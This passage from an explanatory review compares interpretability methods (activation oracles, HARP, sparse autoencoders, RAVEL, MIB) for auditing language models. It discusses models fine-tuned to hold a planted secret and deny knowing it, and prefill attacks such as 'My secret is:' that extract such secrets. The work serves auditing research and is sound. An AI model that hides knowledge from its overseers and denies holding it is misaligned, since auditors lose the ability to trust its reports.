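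The oracle's score also depends on how many activations it receives. On a task about why a model is about to change its mind, Bauer and colleagues found that the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it read the full text. More tokens also give the oracle more text to reconstruct, but Qwen3-8B already had all of it.

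Jakkli and colleagues also found cases where an oracle added information. They steered a model towards talking like a pirate, and at a low steering strength the oracle detected a difference that a language model reading the output did not. They also asked the oracle why a model was about to change course. Its answer was correct, specific and not obvious from the preceding text in about 5% of some 2,300 cases. Oracles therefore seem able to report more than the text reveals, but not often enough for a user to trust any single answer.

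Another check was to remove the activations altogether. On topics that Chinese models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because fine-tuning had weakened the oracle's own censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the later conference version, recommends this check for all evaluations of oracles.

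### Models with a secret

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by giving a model a secret that the input text doesn't contain. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version of the model has one secret word, such as "gold", and gives hints about it without saying it. The 300 training conversations don't contain the word, so the model has to infer it from them.

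Other versions assume that the user is a woman or that the user is a man. Their training data contained 500 personal questions with answers that suit the assumed gender, along with examples in which the model denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked that each model acts on its secret. When asked to give hints about a word of their choice, the word-game models choose their secret word, and the gender models pick the answer that fits the assumed gender.

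A small language model, the auditor, then guesses the secret from the model's replies. Adding information from the activations generally improved its guesses. The same kind of information from the original Gemma model didn't help, so the improvement came from the secret and not just from the extra text.

Balasubramanian and Feizi ran their secret-word test on 20 of these word-game models and a similar test on both gender models. None of the methods took the model's reply as input.

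| Method | Secret word | User's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 80% | 0.91 |
| HARP | 73% | 0.94 |
| SAE | 51% | 0.72 |

In the secret-word test, each method received an activation from the marker that opens the model's reply to a prompt such as "Hint me". Reconstructing that prompt reveals nothing about the word. HARP searched its database once and guessed from the ten closest snippets. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that the oracle's success is also largely retrieval, but the similar scores of HARP and the oracle are only weak evidence for this.

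The published scores count related guesses as well as exact matches, so they need a grader, GPT-5 nano, to decide which related guesses qualify. It should accept "fire" for "flame" and "music" for "song" but reject "water" for "ship". This leniency may help HARP and the SAE more than other methods, because both guess from a theme rather than from a question about a word. Reporting exact matches separately would show how much the ranking depends on the leniency.

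The oracle's lead of seven points is also uncertain. Each of the 20 words has ten prompts, but the difference between the two methods varies by word. If its standard deviation across words is 0.3, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.07, as large as the lead.

Guessing would score 0.5 for gender. HARP subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and checks whether the difference points towards "female" or "male". The SAE's accuracy is no better than chance unless the researchers first discard every label that doesn't mention gender. The scores look precise because there are about 100 prompts of each type, but the test covers only two models and therefore only two secrets.

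A correct guess shows that the activation contains the secret, and the behavioural checks show that the model acts on it. But the model may be acting on a different copy of the secret. Deleting the direction that HARP finds and checking whether the hints change would test this.

The best methods for discovering the secrets often didn't use the activations. Cywiński and colleagues started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. On the gender models and a third type, which follows hidden instructions in code, this kind of attack let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time. Methods that read activations did worse when the researchers asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a request without retrieving the secret, so the activations may not contain it.

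### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

A secret that researchers plant by fine-tuning may leave much clearer traces than something a model learned in ordinary training. The strongest evidence comes from an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, who fine-tuned the word-game and gender models without unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made reading the word from them "unrealistically effective". In the new version, they mixed in more than ten times as many unrelated examples.

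This may affect the comparison with HARP. Cywiński and colleagues describe training models on three secret words, while Balasubramanian and Feizi use 20, so some of the 20 may predate the change. If so, all three secret-word scores could be too high. The methods might still rank in the same order, but one that is good at finding an obvious trace isn't necessarily good at finding a faint one.

Even the revised models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely across the activations. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar warning about their oracle, which they tested on models fine-tuned to change in only a few ways.

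A model with a planted secret can also be compared with the untouched original. HARP's gender test relies on this comparison, and an oracle is usually trained from a model without the secret. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe...* instead trains oracles from two models that already have an unusual habit, one involving Italian food and the other military submarines, and finds that the oracles rarely identify it. A developer who suspects that a habit arose during pretraining would also have no clean model to start from.

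Planted secrets are still useful despite this objection, because a method that can't find an easy secret probably won't find a hard one. Success is weaker evidence than failure, but it becomes stronger if the method keeps working as researchers mix in more unrelated data or use more rounds of training.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone

Tests can also use facts that a model learned in ordinary pretraining. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in. The researchers run the model on a prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo. They then replace only the part of the Paris activation that supposedly represents the country with the same part of the Tokyo activation. If the method is right, the model should give Japan as the country Paris is in but still give French as the language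 spoken there.

RAVEL measures how often the chosen attribute changes as intended and how often the others stay the same, then averages the two scores. Copying the entire activation might change every attribute and score 1 and 0, while copying nothing would score 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so a method has to be selective to do better. The expected answers are known in advance, so matching words is enough to score the model's answers.

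This test is stricter than AxBench's steering test. The copied values come from the model's own activations, so they stay closer to normal use than a large added vector. A direction that changes the country and the language together would lose points here, whereas it might get full marks on AxBench if the output mentioned Japan.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extends this approach to the steps of a computation. In one of its two parts, researchers specify a quantity that the model might compute on the way to an answer, such as the carried digit in an addition. A method has to locate that quantity in the activations, and swapping in its value from another problem should change the answer as the arithmetic implies. On this test, a method trained on such swaps did best, and SAE features were no better than the activation's individual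 entries. The other part tests methods for finding the model components responsible for a task.

Training on the swaps gives that method an advantage, but it may also find directions the model doesn't use. In the earlier example, the activation is $(a, b, c)$ and the later layers write JSON in proportion to $a + c$. The direction halfway between $b$ and $c$ is $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Copying the value along this direction from a JSON text, $(1, 1, 0)$, into another text, $(0, 0, 0)$, gives $(0, ½, ½)$, which raises the output from 0 to ½. The swap seems to have changed the model's representation of JSON, even though the model normally uses only $a$.

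Deleting the direction changes the JSON text's activation to $(1, ½, -½)$ and lowers the output from 1 to ½, so this test doesn't expose the mistake. Copying $b$ and $c$ separately exposes it, since neither changes the output. The two parts are easy to separate in this example, but in a real model researchers would first have to work out which part of a direction the later layers ignore.
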